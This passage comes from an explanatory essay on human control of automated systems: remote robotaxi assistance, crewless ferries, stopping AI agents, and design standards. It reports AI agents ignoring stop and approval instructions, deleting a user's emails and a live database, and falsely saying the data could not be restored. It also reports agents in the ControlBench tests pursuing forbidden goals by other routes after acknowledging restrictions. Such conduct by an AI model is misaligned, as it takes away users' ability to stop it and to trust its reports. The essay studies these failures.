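Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had the means to intervene, so the case does not fit the simplest version of Elish's idea. She was responsible for looking at her phone, but Uber was responsible for giving one person a long monitoring task, of a kind Bainbridge had warned about decades earlier, and relying so heavily on her to stay attentive.

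Blame can also shift too far from operators to design. Johnsen and Park rightly reject the popular claim that human error causes 80% of shipping accidents, because nobody has found a scientific basis for it. But they then describe a discussion that they started from the assumption that poor design causes 80% of all accidents, while the studies they cite put the share at 40–50%. Assigning each accident a single cause is misleading anyway, because the same accident can require both a bad design and a bad decision.

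### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. It describes a kind of control that keeps people morally responsible for what a machine does, even when nobody is steering it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it in 2018. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to human reasons and intentions. Under the tracing condition, one or more people must be able to control the system and bear moral responsibility for its actions.

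Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) turns these ideas into nine principles for designing and evaluating systems. His version of tracing requires people who are knowledgeable, capable and able to act, and who understand both the system's limits and their own moral position. Other principles cover backup safeguards, clear roles for humans and machines, and updates to the machine or people's training as experience grows. He also distinguishes proximal control, by people close to the operation, from distal control, by designers, regulators and others further away.

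Situated controllability covers only proximal control. Calvert's framework also includes the people who decided years earlier which controls the operator would have, which would be useful in a case like Fukushima. But it does not specify how much proximal control is enough. Designers and regulators might formally satisfy the tracing condition while the person on duty can do nothing. The framework also sets no time limit for an intervention, so an engineer who can correct the software next month and a driver who can brake now both count as having some control.

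Flemisch and colleagues relate control to ability, authority and responsibility. They trace the idea back to wooden spears about 300,000 years old, which a hunter could aim but could not influence after throwing. They call effective control meaningful only if it also meets social and ethical standards. A drug dealer may control an attack dog effectively, but their example of meaningful control is a police officer with a well-trained dog.

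In an earlier article, *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (2012), Flemisch and others proposed an order for these quantities:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should not have more authority than they have the ability to use, or more responsibility than authority. This rule adds a check that situated controllability lacks, because an operator's means may be adequate for one duty but not another. Writing the rule with inequality signs is only a metaphor, since nobody has a common unit for ability and responsibility. The rule also has to refer to a particular time, because the pilots in the simulator studies had authority over the aircraft throughout their careers, but their ability to fly it precisely varied with practice.

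Johnsen and Park draw on human factors to define meaningful human control as the ability of a whole system of humans, technology and organisation to be controlled by humans so as to avoid accidents, within the limits of human abilities. This definition covers staffing, fatigue and alarm design, which philosophical accounts often leave out. They would not blame operators who had less than roughly three to ten minutes to understand a new situation.

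Such a rule would protect the SAS captain, who had less than a minute. But it would not suit every case, since drivers often have to respond within seconds, and Johnsen and Park themselves treat driving as a more structured task. The outcome alone is also weak evidence of the means a crew had, which is a problem for their statement that accidents reveal the quality of meaningful human control.

### Control and oversight

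Laws and company policies often call for "oversight" when they may mean control. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures that people or machines take before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight either concerns policy and governance or takes place after the event, as when an auditor reviews a system's past decisions. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. A manager who carefully reviews a trading program's log the next day may still have no means to stop losses as they happen.

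Whether a person oversees a system or helps control it depends partly on where one draws the system's edge. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a person who rejects faulty products at the end of an automated production line. That person oversees the system's output if the system is only the machinery, but is part of its control if the system includes quality control. Situated controllability avoids this ambiguity because it depends on what the person can change and when. The inspector can keep a bad product from reaching customers but may be unable to stop the machine from making another.

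Sterz, Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), use "oversight" in a wider sense that includes intervening. They wrote partly to clarify the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act. In their account, a person can oversee a system effectively only under four conditions:

- **Causal power**: the person can sufficiently influence the system and its effects.
- **Epistemic access**: the person has suitable access to knowledge about the relevant parts of the situation.
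- **Self-control**: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions**: the person means to do what the role requires.

The first two correspond closely to a control that works and the operator's knowledge that it is needed. The other two add cases that Stensson and Jansson's question about means would not cover. An exhausted operator may know what to do but fail to do it, and one who cares only about finishing the shift may not try.

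The list is less clear about time and permission. Two operators may have the same button and the same information, but one may have 30 seconds to act and the other 30 minutes. Authority could count as part of causal power, but it is worth checking separately because adding a missing control takes engineering, while granting missing permission takes a change in the rules. "Sufficient" and "suitable" also need a standard for each job, such as a minimum time margin or a minimum success rate in drills.

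### Should responsibility ever exceed the means to act?

The rule that nobody should have more responsibility than means rests on the old moral principle that people can have a duty to do something only if they can do it. It would be unfair to blame the SAS captain for not pressing a switch to stop a function he had never heard of. Tsamados and colleagues distinguish two reasons for keeping humans in control: to correct a machine that malfunctions, and to make decisions that need a morally accountable person. The rule also discourages companies from trying to appear safe by naming someone as accountable without giving that person the means to correct a malfunction.

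But people can be responsible for lacking the means. A driver who falls asleep cannot brake, yet we still blame them if they set out knowing they were exhausted. A captain who agrees to sail with steering he knows is broken cannot excuse a collision by saying the ship would not turn. If the rule covered only the moment of the accident, operators could escape responsibility by letting their skills decay, and companies could escape it by removing the controls.

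How far this objection applies to an operator depends on what they knew and whether they could refuse. The SAS pilots did not knowingly accept a role they lacked the means to perform. An employee who knows there are too few staff may have already complained, and may lose their job by refusing to work. Signing a job description is weak evidence of a free and informed choice. The objection is usually stronger against the firm, which designs the role, can test whether people can perform it, and can slow or stop the operation if they can't.

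The rule also treats several kinds of responsibility as one. Someone can fairly be blamed for not intervening only if they could have intervened, but they can be required to report what happened either way. A company may also owe compensation for harm caused by its equipment, even if nobody on duty could have prevented it.

A more defensible version of the rule would blame operators only for failing to do what they could have done at the time. It would hold people responsible for missing means of intervention according to their power to supply them or to refuse the work. At Fukushima, this would clear the staff on duty, but not the company or the regulators. If a fault was unforeseeable and everyone had prepared reasonably, there may be damage to repair and victims to compensate even though no one did anything wrong.

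## When the operator acts through a network or a written instruction

A pilot sits in the aircraft, and a plant operator can usually walk to the valve. But the person responsible for a driverless taxi may be in another country, and their commands have to cross a wireless network to reach the car. Someone using an AI agent may be able to control it only through a text box, and the language model may not interpret an instruction as the user meant it.

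### Remote driving and remote assistance

People can help a driverless vehicle from a distance in two ways. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over the network. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself, and a person gives it information or advice when it meets a situation its software cannot handle.

American robotaxi companies mainly use remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) draws on answers from seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Tesla said its staff could also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

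The companies that disclosed their average delays reported roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds in one direction. At Motional, information took 0.3 seconds to travel from the vehicle to the operator and 0.08 seconds back. A car driven remotely at 50 km/h with those delays would cover about 5.3 metres between an event in front of the camera and the arrival of the driver's command, even if the driver reacted instantly. At 10 miles per hour it would cover 1.7 metres. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent limit for remote assistance.

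A stationary car that needs advice can tolerate a delay of a third of a second, but it may have to wait much longer for someone to become free.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. The Voice of San Francisco reports testimony from Waymo manager Chinmay Jain that the cars coped early in the outage. The trouble grew as the outage continued into the evening.

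More than 1,500 cars stalled for two minutes or longer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo suspended its service. Its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and first responders moved two.

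Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. This ratio could work on most days and still fail in a blackout. If each request takes an assistant half a minute and each car needs help once an hour on an ordinary day, about 25 of the 70 assistants are busy at any moment, and hardly any car has to wait.

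Now suppose that 1,500 cars request help at once. Seventy assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits more than ten minutes. Nor does the queue then disappear, because each car that gets an answer drives on to another dark light. If N cars each drive for d minutes between requests, and c assistants take s minutes per request, the average wait settles at about

wait = Ns/c − s − d

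whenever that is more than zero. With four minutes of driving between requests, each car waits about 6.2 minutes every time. Keeping up with demand would take about 167 assistants, even if no car in any other city needed one.

A small staff can serve many cars only because the cars usually need help at different times. During a blackout, many cars need help at once, just as a single voltage surge can knock out two backup power supplies. A ratio of operators to vehicles therefore means little unless the company also states how many vehicles might need help at the same time.

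San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that some of the assistants were in the Philippines, and Markey's office also criticised Waymo for using staff abroad. By Waymo's figures, distance added 0.1 seconds in each direction, while the stalled cars waited at least two minutes. In this event the queue delayed the cars far more than the distance did, though there may be other reasons to want assistants nearby.

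Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. Jain said the company could now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars don't need to contact an assistant at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One message then replaces hundreds of individual answers. But a mistake in that message could affect every car that received it, and the remedy applies only to power cuts.

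### A narrow view

A remote assistant can also answer promptly and be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), NTSB's preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus loading children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. After other vehicles passed the bus, the car prompted an assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car illegally drove past, as The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) recounts.

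All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In this case the car had acted correctly until the assistant's answer let it proceed. The office asked whether a delayed picture or unfamiliarity with American traffic rules might explain the error. Either is possible, but the form of the question put to the assistant may matter too, because someone who joins a scene halfway through and has to answer yes or no has had little chance to build up situation awareness.

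People at the scene can see what the car should do but may have no way to make it do so, because a police officer's hand signal works only if the software recognises it. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways, citing two incidents described in Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three cars had entered a closed construction area, and separately a car had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo then recalled its software to correct how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*).

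A telephone line can connect the person who sees the problem with the person who can correct it. A 2024 California law required companies, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. That would be much faster than 53 minutes, but it covers only making contact. A deputy chief of the city's fire department told the supervisors that remote staff sometimes could not move a car even after firefighters had reached them.

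### Stopping safely without the operator

Companies often decide where remote operation is acceptable by measuring network quality. Brettin and colleagues consider this a poor basis for safety because a sufficiently reliable connection is almost impossible to guarantee. They propose letting a remote operator control or guide a vehicle only where it could stop safely by itself if the connection failed.

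Their example is an automated car that reaches a construction site its software was not designed for. A remote operator guides it through, but the connection fails halfway. The operator can no longer control the car, and the designers of its automated driving system don't know whether it can stop safely in these conditions. Nobody has defined what should happen next. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

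A standard fallback is to brake in a straight line. In earlier work, some of the same researchers simulated this on a city street with another vehicle following and concluded that it could be unsafe. They therefore want a dedicated fallback system that chooses where and how to stop based on the surroundings. The operator could then use remote control outside the main software's limits, but only within the fallback system's limits. This restriction would leave some vehicles without an operator's help in the difficult places where they most need it.

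A mass stoppage in Wuhan, China, shows that stopping can be dangerous. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped because of what police called a system malfunction. AP reports that one passenger saw a message promising staff within five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger eventually got out alone. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, another man said he had spent nearly two hours on a ring road with lorries passing on both sides, and that the system repeatedly cut off his calls for help. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions, but police reported no injuries. The police did not identify a lost connection as the cause, so the case does not test the proposal directly, but a car standing in a fast lane has not reached a safe stop in Brettin and colleagues' sense.

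Their criterion also applies to one vehicle at a time. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the parking area for San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and how stalled cars later blocked key streets and trapped shuttle buses. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of battery in the traffic jam. Thirty cars can close a street where one car waiting at the side may be harmless. A commentary from Stanford CIS on the December blackout notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free them in a particular order. That would be hard for assistants who treat every car as a separate request.

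An emergency can both create the need for help and break the connection the operator needs to provide it. The December power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

### Emergencies on a ferry without a crew

Unlike a stopped car, a stopped boat can drift, and its passengers cannot walk away. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of emergencies that the researchers staged on *MF Estelle*, a small automated ferry that carries up to 24 passengers across a canal in Stockholm. The ferry normally has one operator on board. For the exercise, the researchers covered the bridge windows and left the operator with camera feeds, a chart with sensor data, and the thruster controls, as if he were on shore.

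First a dummy fell overboard. Then a simulated battery fire forced the passengers to leave, and finally the operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards an obstacle. Firefighters from the city took part and estimated that a rescue boat would normally take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if crews were busy. Until it arrived, the operator would depend on what he could do remotely and on passengers willing to throw a lifebuoy or keep pointing at the person in the water.

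The operator found the work calmer than a safety drill on board and felt this helped him think clearly. He also warned that it could feel like a video game, so people might respond with too little urgency. Even with only one ferry to watch, he was overloaded at busy moments because he also had to deal with the radio, the rescue services and the passengers, which he described as "too many external links".

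Nobody could remotely activate the ferry's below-deck firefighting system. Firefighters who boarded an uncrewed vessel would also lack the crew who normally explain how everything works, and one firefighter doubted that all of his colleagues would want to operate an unfamiliar computer screen. The participants wanted clearly marked physical controls on board, such as a lever that drops the anchor even when the connection is down, and suggested using the same simple panel on every such vessel. Designers would have to make these controls easy for a firefighter to use but hard for a passenger to trigger by accident.

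The exercise involved one operator on a calm day, and the researchers had briefed everyone in advance. The operator was on the ferry, so he didn't experience the delays of a real remote connection. After he lost control of the ferry, he could still drop its anchor remotely, but a real network failure might have disabled that too. The study is useful for finding missing controls, but it can't show how often a remote crew would manage without them.

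### Stopping an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending email, running commands or making purchases. Users mostly control agents by writing to them. A brake pedal is built to have the same effect each time, but the effect of a written instruction depends on how the model interprets it and on the rest of the text it is processing.

A user who wants an agent to stop can do three different things.

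| What the user does | What this acts on | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to stop | The model's next steps, if it follows the message | A command already under way, or the whole task |
| Cuts off its access to an account | What the agent can do through that account | Actions through other accounts |
| Ends its process | The program that runs the agent | Jobs it has started on other machines or handed to other agents |

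In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described being unable to use her phone to stop an AI agent. She had told the agent, built with the open-source program OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting them anyway. By her account, her inbox was so large that the software had condensed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction to wait. She knew what was wrong and had the right to intervene, but the messages she sent telling the agent to stop did not work, and she had to run to the computer it was on to end the process.

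Seven months earlier, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had told a coding agent from the company Replit to make no more changes without permission. The agent deleted his live database, then told him that he could not restore the data. He found that he could. The two cases show that a written instruction can fail to restrain an agent, and that an agent's description of the damage may be wrong. Both accounts come from the users themselves, and two cases are too few to show how common such failures are.

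Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has done. Lemkin recovered his data because an earlier copy existed. A user may be able to dispute a payment but cannot count on getting the money back, and someone who has read an email will still know what it said. If the agent has asked another agent to do part of the work, or has scheduled a command to run later, that work may still go ahead after the first agent has stopped.

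Stopping in the middle of a task can also cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two systems and deletes each original before writing the copy. If the user stops the agent between those steps, a record is lost. Like the car in the construction site, the agent needs a safe state it can reach without further help. A program that copies each record and checks the copy before deleting the original is safe to stop at any point.

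### Effective controllability

Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that training a model to behave well does not ensure that people can stop it when it behaves badly. They define controllability as people's ability to dependably stop, overrule, redirect or restrict a running AI system by giving it explicit signals. The system must also stay useful without such signals, which rules out an agent that is easy to control only because it refuses to do anything. They list five properties that a controllable system needs.

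- **Authority**: signals have a clear order of priority, and a safety restriction prevails over the task.
- **Interruptibility**: a stop takes effect in time, and the agent does not continue by another route or by delegating the work.
- **Runtime enforceability**: the system enforces limits during use, for example by blocking a forbidden action, and does not rely on training alone.
- **Persistence**: a restriction stays in force through long tasks and later messages.
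- **Auditability**: the system records control signals and decisions so that people can check them afterwards.

Older machines have also lacked some of these properties. The throttle lever on SAS flight 751 crept forward when the captain let go, and MCAS activated again five seconds after the pilots released the trim switches. In both cases the operator's intervention did not persist. In Yue's case, too, an instruction that applied at the start later stopped restraining the agent.

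Li and colleagues also built a benchmark, ControlBench, with 900 risky computer tasks. Each task has a goal, a safety or control condition, and a behaviour that the agent should not complete. They tested OpenClaw agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agents continued towards the forbidden result in 63% of tasks. Two kinds of added safeguard reduced this only to 58% and 59%. For tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the rate was at least 90% in every version.

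Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the same goal in another way. A reply such as "I have stopped" is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stopped. The valve light at Three Mile Island was misleading in the same way, because it showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent.

The 63% figure comes from tests in which the researchers generated many of the tasks with techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and counted both harmful advice and forbidden actions as failures. No user was watching the agents and trying to intervene, so the figure does not estimate how often ordinary users would fail to stop an agent. The tests covered only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, and did not include the complete control system that Li and colleagues propose. They are good evidence that written restrictions and add-on safeguards were unreliable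 for these agents, but they do not show what would happen if a user cut off an agent's access or ended its process.

The five properties also leave out the user. An agent could have all of them while its owner is asleep, does not understand what the agent is doing, or has never learned where the stop control is. Effective controllability is a property of the machine, while situated controllability requires an operator who is in a position to use the controls.

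### Intervening without ending the task

Users often want to change one thing and let the agent carry on. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) calls this kind of temporary change an "intervention", after which the automation resumes. An emergency stop instead ends the process, and reconfiguration changes the system permanently.

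One of Herrmann's examples is a car that parks itself. If a group of small children approaches, the driver can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver can take over and park by hand, or tell the car to turn earlier just this once. Each of these interventions takes more mental effort than the last. Interventions that take still more effort include trying out changes to see what would happen, setting rules for a future period, and influencing several processes at once while keeping track of side effects.

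The same levels apply to automated decisions. Suppose an AI system warns that a pump in a factory needs replacing. The plant operator can reject the warning, or temporarily raise the threshold that triggers it. She can also check whether the higher threshold would have missed earlier failures. By intervening, she can learn how far to trust the system.

Herrmann thinks interventions should be exceptional, because a system that needs constant correction needs reconfiguring or replacing. He also wants each one to end automatically after a set time or event, in case users forget to switch the automation back on. This is sensible for a heating system, but it can be dangerous if the fault is still there. On the 737 MAX, for example, an automatic restart of MCAS would have put the aircraft back in danger. It would be safer to let an intervention expire by itself only when the automation is known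 to be working properly, and otherwise to require the operator's agreement.

A user might do well to forbid an AI agent from emailing one client while the rest of its work continues. That is less wasteful than ending the process, but it depends on the agent applying the restriction correctly. If the user has reason to doubt that it will, cutting off its access to email is safer. Herrmann's chapter is a conceptual framework and does not establish that users with more ways to intervene choose the right one under pressure.

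### What carries over from pilots and plant operators

Some lessons from cockpits and control rooms apply to agents because they do not depend on who the operator is. A control has to act on the process, and the operator has to reach it before the harm is done. If an agent deletes ten emails a second and its user needs a minute to get to the computer, the agent will have deleted 600 emails by then. Knight Capital is a close precedent because its staff were also trying to diagnose a program that kept acting faster than any person could.

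Bainbridge's argument applies only in part, because it concerns processes that someone has to keep stable, and many agents can pause without harm. A person who stops an agent halfway through a report does not have to take over within seconds, as the pilot of an aircraft would. This advantage disappears if the agent is running something that cannot wait, such as a hospital's computer network. Pausing also does not help with actions that are over in an instant.

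Findings about attention, skill and recovery after failures are harder to transfer to people supervising agents that act on computers, because the experiments tested people such as pilots, drivers, students, plant crews and doctors. Someone watching an agent's log could plausibly lose concentration, as people do in vigilance experiments, or forget how to do a task after delegating it for a year. But an agent, unlike an autopilot, can explain its actions in words. This might help users notice problems sooner, or it might reassure them with a wrong explanation.

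The user's background may matter as well. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that results from students apply to licensed plant crews. Most people who use agents have no licence, simulator training or colleague at the next desk, so the student experiments may apply better to them.

Agents can request approval before doing anything irreversible, which gives the user a chance to intervene before any harm occurs. But if one person runs ten agents and each requests approval every five minutes, the user has an average of 30 seconds to review each request and no time for anything else. A user who approves requests faster to keep up may be no better informed than the remote assistant who answered the question about the school bus.

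## Designing for intervention and testing it

Designers can make it easier for operators to intervene, or they can make the system depend less on intervention. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues note in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (2025) that keeping people able to intervene becomes harder as systems become more automated and complex.

### Independent manual controls

The simplest design is a manual control that shares as little as possible with the automation it may have to replace. The control needs its own connection to the process, and the operator needs instruments that do not rely on the computer that may be faulty. In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made this its policy for digital safety systems. It called for displays and manual controls in the main control room that were independent of the safety computers and of a different design, so that one software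 error could not disable both.

Emergency stops on factory machines must work even when the normal controls do not. Under the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, pressing one must either cut the power to the motors immediately or bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cut the power. The standard allows a controlled stop because cutting the power immediately can be dangerous. A heavy drum that loses power may keep spinning for a minute, when its motor could have braked it in seconds.

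A control can be independent of the computer and still be unusable, like the stiff hand wheel on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Designers therefore need to test a manual control under the conditions in which someone would need it. Operators also need to use it regularly, to stay in practice and to check that it hasn't seized up.

### Portable pumps and generators

Workers at Fukushima had to improvise with batteries and fire engines. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for events outside their design basis, and the industry developed a strategy called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". It has three phases. First, operators rely on installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, and switch off less important loads to make the batteries last. Then they connect portable generators and pumps kept on site. Finally, more equipment arrives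 from elsewhere, including two national depots in Memphis and Phoenix that can deliver within 24 hours.

The NRC turned the order into a permanent rule in 2019. Plants must plan for a natural event that cuts off all alternating-current power and normal access to the water that carries away the reactor's heat. The rule doesn't specify the type of event. Staff can connect a pump in much the same way after a flood or an earthquake, so they don't need to predict which will happen.

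Plants also install the connection points in advance to avoid a mismatch like the one between the sockets at Fukushima, and they provide alternatives in case staff cannot reach the first ones. Under the industry's guide, a site should have at least one more set of the main portable equipment than it has reactors.

FLEX depends on people having hours to act. Suppose the batteries last eight hours, and staff need five to move a generator into place, connect it and start it. That leaves a time margin of three hours, which debris on the road could use up.

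The equipment must also survive the event. The rule requires plants to protect it against natural events as severe as those in their original design basis. An earlier draft used the newer estimates of flood and earthquake hazards that the NRC had requested after Fukushima, but a majority of the commissioners removed that requirement and left the matter to be decided plant by plant. If a plant has done only what the rule requires, a flood larger than its designers assumed could destroy the portable pumps as well as the installed ones.

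### Sharing the steering wheel

Drivers have seconds to intervene where a plant crew may have hours, so they cannot fetch equipment or read a procedure. One proposal is to keep them steering all the time through shared control, in which the person and the machine perform the same task at the same time. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether this works better than traded control, in which the driver and the automation take turns.

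In haptic shared control, the automation applies light forces to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The steering wheel stays mechanically connected to the front wheels. If the automation starts to steer the car out of the lane, the driver feels the pull and can resist it without switching anything off.

Abbink argues for this design mainly as a way to let drivers catch the automation's errors, and he considers any improvement in ordinary driving a bonus. He cites an experiment by Flemisch and others in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control recovered easily and stayed on the road, while those who had traded control started steering too late.

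De Winter argues for traded control. In one simulator study, shared control reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane only from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, while their speed rose from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h. At the same braking rate, that speed increase makes the braking distance about 15% longer, which is a large increase in exchange for driving 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre. The researchers could prevent the speeding by making the steering forces fade above a certain speed.

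De Winter also expects conflicts between the driver and the car. If the car starts to overtake while the driver is trying to stay in the lane, they will push the wheel in opposite directions, and software that predicts the driver's intentions will sometimes be wrong. Shared control might not preserve skill either, since research on how people learn movements has found that physical guidance can hamper learning.

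These objections weaken the case for shared control in routine driving, but most do not address Abbink's main claim, which is about failures. The curve experiment supports that claim. Yet de Winter and colleagues found only a few studies that tested shared and traded control side by side, so shared control's advantage could depend on the particular car, road and failure. They jointly conclude that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones.

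Abbink would accept traded control once manufacturers take responsibility for what the automation does, but would require shared control as long as drivers must be ready to intervene at any time. This rule would at least stop manufacturers from encouraging drivers to let go of the wheel and then blaming them for not steering.

### Consulting the operator early

Automation can also prepare the operator before it reaches its limits. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg developed such a design for a future air traffic control system, in which a computer keeps aircraft apart while the controller sets goals and makes longer-term plans.

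In one example, two aircraft at the same altitude are on course to pass less than the required 5 nautical miles apart. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but this would bring it closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. The computer cannot ask the controller of that sector for an exception, so it has to consult its own controller.

The system proposes flying the aircraft 1.7 nautical miles closer to the neighbouring sector than allowed, reports that it has detected no conflicting traffic there, and asks for approval. The controller can then decide, without working out the manoeuvre, whether to call that sector. If the system only asked whether to turn the aircraft left or right, the controller would have to study the traffic in detail.

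The computer also chooses when to ask. It estimates the controller's workload, for example by tracking their eyes, and looks for a moment late enough for a reliable forecast but early enough for the controller to consider the answer. If there is no good moment, or the controller does not reply, it turns the aircraft left onto a longer but safe route.

This arrangement works well for decisions that are safe either way, and Nylin and colleagues intend it only for those, leaving emergencies to alarms and backup systems. They worked through one scripted scenario and have not tested the design with controllers. The computer can only ask for help with limits it recognises, and a well-prepared question could also hide a mistake. If the computer has missed an aircraft in the next sector, its reassuring summary gives the controller less reason to look, much as a yes-or-no question may have misled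 the remote assistant in Austin.

### Fallbacks that need no operator

In some emergencies there is no time to consult anyone. Automatic emergency braking may act only when a collision is less than about 0.8 seconds away. As Abbink points out, it creates few of the usual problems of automation, because drivers don't keep accelerating in the belief that the car will stop itself.

Other fallbacks are for when an operator cannot respond. Many trains brake automatically if the driver stops operating a pedal or button. Some light aircraft can choose an airport and land if the pilot passes out. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 nuclear reactor to keep itself cool for 72 hours without operators or alternating-current power, using gravity and the natural circulation of water and air.

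A fallback is much less useful if it fails together with the system it protects. If a car's main computer also controls its emergency stop, one fault may disable both. False readings can also trigger a fallback when nothing is wrong. Drivers have reported that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, sometimes braked with no vehicle ahead. Emergency braking that relies on similar sensors could do the same at a more dangerous moment.

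A fallback brings the machine to a state its designers chose, such as a standstill. Even when the fallback works perfectly, that state is not always safe, and an operator may then need to move the machine again. A fallback therefore reduces the need for human intervention but does not always remove it.

### The driver in the safety calculation

Carmakers decide how reliable a system must be partly by estimating whether drivers could cope with its failure. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sorts failures into four controllability classes. The last column below shows the safety level that the standard requires for each class if the failure could kill someone in a common driving situation. Level D is the strictest.

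| Class | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | Practically all | None |
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% | B |
| C2, normally controllable | From 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

A carmaker that claims class C1 instead of C3 can therefore build the system to level B instead of level D. This is reasonable if drivers can cope. But the standard's estimates assume that the driver is fit to drive, has a licence and is obeying the law, including the duty to take care. It is less realistic to assume that a driver is attentive when the automation steers for an hour.

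Suppose attentive drivers avoid harm in 99.5% of cases and inattentive drivers in 60%. If one driver in ten is inattentive when the system fails, about 96% of all drivers avoid harm, and the failure belongs in C2. If three in ten are inattentive, the share falls to about 88% and the failure belongs in C3, although a test with only attentive drivers would have put it in C1.

Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, argued that automation challenges the use of human control as the main way to reduce hazards, and that engineers need to rethink controllability for cars that share control with a driver. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, and Michael Wagner argued in 2016 that engineers cannot claim credit for a driver's ability to correct failures in a fully driverless car, so C3 is the natural controllability class.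 Boeing made a related mistake in its assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

### A specification for controllable AI

In April 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, TS 8200, on controlling AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers four areas:

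- **State**: whether a controller can observe the system's state and move it to another one.
- **Transfer of control**: how control passes between the system and whoever intervenes, and what this costs.
- **Uncertainty**: how to deal with doubt on either side during the transfer.
- **Verification and validation**: how to test that control is effective.

It is useful to consider how disruptive an intervention would be, because people will hesitate to make a disruptive one. Suppose an AI system schedules a warehouse's deliveries, and taking over from it means stopping all the lorries for an hour. The staff may then tolerate a growing fault for too long. If they can take over one route at a time, they can act on a weaker suspicion.

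Uncertainty about who is in control during a transfer is also a practical danger. After the Interflug autopilot disconnected, the crew thought it was still flying the plane. A person can also believe that the automation has taken over when it has not. A display that shows who is in control can reduce this risk, as can a handover that takes effect only when the other side confirms it.

The ISO/IEC specification defines the controller as "a human or another external agent" and leaves open which is in charge. A system that another computer can stop might therefore count as controllable even if no person is in a position to stop it.

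### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

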